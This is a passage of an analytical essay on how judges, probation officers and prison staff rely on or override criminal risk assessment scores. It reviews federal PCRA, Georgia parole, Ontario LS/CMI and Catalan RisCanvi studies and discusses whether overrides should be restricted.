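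The review also cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which found that introducing a risk instrument multiplied the odds of incarceration by 0.63. That would lower a court's incarceration rate from 50% to about 39%, which most court administrators would consider a lot, though the review calls the reduction small. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

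The review doesn't cite Albright's study of Kentucky, which is probably the strongest evidence against its claim of modest effects. In Kentucky, the recommendation made judges noticeably more lenient in marginal cases. They still overruled it more often than not, so they weren't over-relying on it. But the study does show that an instrument's effect can depend on the recommendation attached to it, so small effects in Dane County are a poor guide to what a stronger default would do.

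A judge who often overrules the score may still rely on it too much in particular cases. In Dane County, showing the judge the score made cash bail more common among people for whom the score recommended it, even though the score's main fault was recommending cash bail too often. Some of those extra cash bail decisions were probably mistakes that the judge would not have made alone, even if better decisions in other cases offset them.

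There is much less evidence for this conclusion in sentencing. The review's main evidence from real sentencing courts is Stevenson and Doleac's work on Virginia, where judges used the scores less over time. It is reasonable to guess that sentencing judges elsewhere don't defer too much either, but nobody has run a trial like Dane County's on sentencing.

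## Probation and prison staff: how often officers override a score

The bail judges in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city could overrule a score on their own authority, but many probation officers must first get a supervisor's approval. Researchers have studied officers' overrides on a much larger scale than judges' and have mostly found that the officers' overrides made predictions less accurate. It is harder to say whether the officers were wrong, because an override also changes how much supervision a person gets, which may affect what the person does next.

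### What officers decide and who must approve it

A probation officer uses the score to set a person's supervision level, which determines how often the two meet and whether the officer visits the person's home. The level may also affect which treatment the person gets. A sentencing judge usually decides once, but the officer can change the level later, for instance if the person finishes treatment or loses a job. Prison staff use scores for similar choices, and for advice on leave and parole.

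Like the Kentucky judges in Albright's account, officers can expect more blame for being too lenient than for being too strict. An officer also has a supervisor, who can ask why she lowered the risk level of someone who then committed a serious crime.

According to the Virginia Department of Corrections' *Statewide Community-Based Corrections System Status Report FY2025* (2025), officers assess people with COMPAS-R, a revised COMPAS, and assign them to high, medium or low supervision. Low-risk people go to a unit that supervises about 11,000 people, largely through a phone app that recognises faces and voices. An officer who wants a different level must first get a supervisor's approval. Officers review high-risk cases every six months and medium-risk cases every twelve, and they need approval to depart from those results too. The department cites 2024 standards from the American Probation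 and Parole Association, which advise agencies to have supervisors approve overrides only when appropriate, to limit their use.

A Virginia judge can decline a recommendation of diversion without giving a reason, while a probation officer in the state can only ask to depart from a score.

### Overrides in federal probation

United States federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores people from 0 to 18 on 15 factors and places them in one of four risk bands: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. Under federal policy, officers should rarely override the score. They may override it for people in four groups, such as those with a sex offence or a severe mental illness, and researchers call these policy overrides. An override for any other reason is discretionary and requires a full written justification. A supervisor must approve both kinds.

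Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied the first assessments of 259,571 people between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode 10.6% of these assessments, and the published counts imply that about 99% of the overrides raised the person's risk level. Officers lowered the level of 33 of the roughly 22,000 people in the high band.

The researchers then checked who had a new arrest within two years. The table covers only the 27,480 people whose risk level officers changed, sorted first by the instrument's level and then by the officer's.

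| Band | New arrest, by the PCRA's band | New arrest, by the officer's band | People in the PCRA's band | People in the officer's band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

The instrument's bands separated these people fairly well, apart from the tiny high band. Under the officers' bands, the moderate and high groups had the same arrest rate, and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Nothing changed for the other 89% of people, so the loss of accuracy across the whole system must be smaller.

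Most of the loss in predictive accuracy came from policy overrides for sex offences. Officers moved 93% of the people concerned into the high band, and the AUC for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51. A fall to around 0.5 was almost inevitable, because when nearly everyone is in one band, nearly every pair of people is tied, and ties count as half in the AUC. For discretionary overrides, where officers judged individuals, the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

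The sex offence policy also had a purpose other than prediction. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, explain that officers were supposed to start these people at the highest level while they investigated, then lower anyone who turned out not to be dangerous. Figures based on the first assessment can't show how often officers later lowered the level. Federal probation has since changed the policy, and officers now wait for a thorough background investigation before assigning a level.

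More than half of the reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides were things the PCRA already measures, and the most common was drug or alcohol problems (25%). The PCRA may give a severe addiction too little weight in some cases, but the officers' changes did not improve the predictions, as they should have if officers were generally right about this.

Some of the other reasons had nothing to do with risk. About 9% of the discretionary overrides cited location monitoring, such as an ankle tag, which takes up a lot of an officer's time. An officer who raises someone's risk level for this reason is recording her workload, apparently because the system has no better place for it, and may agree completely with the score.

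### Was the officer wrong, or did the supervision work?

When a bail judge jails someone, nobody finds out what he would have done outside. Someone whose officer raises his supervision level is still free, so his behavior can be observed, but the extra supervision may have changed it. Suppose the PCRA puts a man in a band with a 7% arrest rate, but his officer thinks his risk is 20% and raises his level. If people like him whose levels were also raised have a 7% arrest rate, we can't tell whether she was wrong and the extra meetings did nothing, or she was right and the meetings reduced the risk.

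Cohen and colleagues reject the second reading because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted bands. This argument fails because both sets of bands cover the same people and the same arrests, so the overall rate had to be the same.

The 2016 study has better evidence, but it isn't independent because it covers the first part of the same period. It takes people who started in the same risk band and compares those whom officers moved to a higher level with those whom officers left where they were.

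| Original band | New arrest within a year, level unchanged | New arrest within a year, raised to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Officers had contact with the low-risk people they raised to high, or with others who knew them, 3.1 times a month on average, compared with 1.1 times for those whose level they left unchanged. It is simpler to suppose that the officers mostly overestimated the risk than that they were right and the extra supervision cancelled the extra risk almost exactly in all three bands, though that is possible. The people whose level they lowered seem to have done about as well as the officers expected, but this comparison rests on 82 people and about six arrests.

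### The Georgia parole study

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper on parole officers in the American state of Georgia, is more favourable to overrides. It uses records of people released on parole from 2013 to 2015. A score from 1 to 10 recommended standard (1–5), high (6–8) or specialised (9–10) supervision. Officers overrode about 24% of 16,140 recommendations, and they lowered the level slightly more often than they raised it (1,959 times against 1,849).

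The main analysis covers the 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off. Within three years, 61% of them were arrested again. The arrest rate was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower when officers raised the level than when they followed the recommendation, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. When officers lowered the level, there was no statistically significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that harsh overrides reduced reoffending and that lenient ones saved resources without increasing it.

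This conclusion is stronger than the design allows. The published regressions compare parolees whose level officers raised with parolees whose level they didn't, and the officers chose whose level to raise. According to the paper, officers were randomly assigned to parolees, so a good test could have compared everyone assigned to officers who often raise levels with everyone assigned to officers who seldom do.

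Assamidanov and Powell answer that officers presumably raise the level of people they consider more dangerous, so the true benefit may be even larger than they estimate. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. The people whose level officers raised had more violent convictions, but they were slightly older and had fewer previous arrests for drugs (1.26 on average, against 1.89) and property crime (1.88 against 2.18). The study measured arrests for any offence, and these people may well have been less likely than the others to be arrested. When the researchers also controlled for criminal history, the estimated benefit shrank from 8.0 points to 6.0. The draft also contains slips, such as two tables that give the numbers of harsh and lenient overrides the opposite way round.

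The study shows that officers don't always override scores in the harsher direction. Georgia's officers lowered levels about as often as they raised them, whereas federal officers almost never lowered one. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that lowering a level reduces the officer's workload.

### Ontario and other Canadian evidence

Staff in Ontario, Canada, use a local version of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), which is related to the questionnaire in Indiana's *Malenchik* case. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) analysed records on 40,539 people. Staff overrode the result in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of the overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the unadjusted ones.

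A smaller Canadian study, Guay and Parent (2018), found a different pattern, according to Cohen and colleagues. Staff overrode the score in only 6.5% of 3,646 LS/CMI cases, and 144 of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level. Predictions for the people whose levels were changed still became less accurate. Staff can apparently be poor at choosing whose level to raise or lower, so telling them to be more lenient wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

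Several of these researchers had a stake in the subject. Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI. Cohen and Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which oversees probation, and Powell worked for the agency that supervises Georgia's parolees. Outside researchers should check the numbers, although these ties don't make the numbers wrong.

### What a low override rate means

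Catalonia, in Spain, is the usual example of a very low override rate. Its prisons use RisCanvi, which rates prisoners as low, medium or high risk for outcomes such as violent reoffending and breaches of prison leave. Staff fill in a 10-item form for most prisoners and a 43-item form for others. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether the resulting level is right. Jordi Camps, a Catalan official, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more".

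That figure is one official's estimate in an interview, and there may be no better one. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs the auditing firm Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that nobody measures how staff handle the system's suggestions.

The 95% figure, if correct, has at least four possible explanations. The validators may agree with the results. They may disagree but defer anyway, as Martínez Cristóbal, a Spanish legal scholar, argues professionals have done because of automation bias. They may be too busy to form a view, or find it too much trouble to record a disagreement. One sign of strain is that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents from 2017 to 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025).

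Staff can also disagree with a result without overriding it. El País (2021) lists impulsivity and emotional instability among RisCanvi's factors, and both are matters of opinion. A psychologist who thinks "medium" is too low can reconsider her answer on impulsivity. If the new result is "high", the records will show that she agreed with it.

To interpret a low override rate, a prison service would need to know how staff rate prisoners before they see the tool's result. Suppose staff write down their own risk level for 100 randomly chosen prisoners, then see RisCanvi's, and override 5. If their level differed from RisCanvi's in only those 5 cases, the low rate reflects agreement. If it differed in 25, they gave way in 20 of those 25, a reliance level of 80%.

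The service would still have to find out why officers deferred to the score. It could compare busy and quiet periods to see whether staff override less when they are rushed. If staff need approval to override, it could count refused requests as well as granted ones, and check whether officers with strict supervisors ask less often. It could also put an obvious mistake, such as a duplicated conviction, into some practice files and see who notices. A log of answers that staff changed after seeing the score would show disagreements that never became overrides.

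AlgorithmWatch reports that a prisoner would find it very hard to appeal against a RisCanvi result, because judges treat the decision as the prison administration's rather than the algorithm's. That is reasonable if staff form their own view, but if they mostly defer to the score, a prisoner can't challenge what in practice decided his case.

### Should agencies restrict overrides?

The case for restricting overrides is fairly strong. Apart from the Georgia study, most of the evidence suggests that overrides make predictions worse, and in the two largest studies they nearly always increased supervision. This burdens both the people supervised and the agency. In the 2016 study, officers raised 1,271 low-risk people to the high level and had about two extra contacts a month for each, or roughly 2,500 a month in total. They could have spent that time on people more likely to reoffend. Developers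 of these instruments have suggested keeping overrides below 10% of assessments, or even at 2% to 3%.

The main objection to restricting overrides is that it turns advice into a rule. The people who build a scale can't anticipate every case. Orton and colleagues give the example of someone with a high score who is physically incapacitated. If her officer can't lower her level, or gives up because the request takes too long, she stays at a level that is obviously wrong. Cohen and colleagues also warn that officers who feel the instrument has replaced their judgement may work around it, by supervising a low-risk person closely anyway or by changing their answers until the score gives the level they want. The official override rate would then fall, but the instrument's data would become less accurate.

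Cohen and colleagues recommend that agencies keep overrides but use them sparingly. I think that is right, but a limit on their number would be crude, because it would discourage the officer with the incapacitated woman as much as one who wants to count a drug problem twice. Supervisor approval isn't an obvious solution either. Federal officers already needed it for every override in these studies, and the overrides still weakened prediction. Approval may have stopped some worse overrides, but the published figures don't include refused requests.

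Restricting particular reasons for an override would make more sense. An agency could reject requests to raise someone's level because of something the score already counts, and record workload separately from risk. Correcting a factual error shouldn't need an override. The agency could also make it as easy to lower a level as to raise one, since the federal figures suggest that officers rarely try to lower one.

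### How an officer's override reaches the judge

Probation officers usually write the presentence report, so an officer may have changed or accepted a risk band before the judge sees it. The 26-year-old from the invented scale has a corrected score of 5, which puts him in the low band, with a recommendation of probation. That score includes 3 points for committing the offence while on probation. Suppose the officer raises him to moderate for the same reason, and the report prints only "moderate risk". The judge can't tell that this is the officer's opinion and not the instrument's result. If she also reads elsewhere in the report that he was on probation, and holds it against him, the same fact has counted three times.

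An unchanged band can also mislead the judge. She may take "low risk" to mean that an experienced officer interviewed the man and agreed with the instrument, when the officer actually doubted the result but didn't want to ask a supervisor to change it. The band then reflects only the instrument's assessment. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that corrections staff were expected to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone looked critically at a particular defendant's score.

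Overrides can also affect later scores. If an officer raises someone to high supervision, she sees him more often and has more chances to notice a missed appointment or a failed drug test. The PCRA counts noncompliance, so his next score may be higher partly because of the override. If he comes back to court, the judge will see a record of violations that might have gone unnoticed under less supervision.

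A presentence report could avoid much of this by printing the original score and band next to any change, with the officer's reason and the approving supervisor's name. The judge could then accept the score and reject the officer's change, or the reverse. This would also help researchers, because when the report prints only the final band, a judge who imposes the sentence the instrument recommended can appear in the data as having overruled it.
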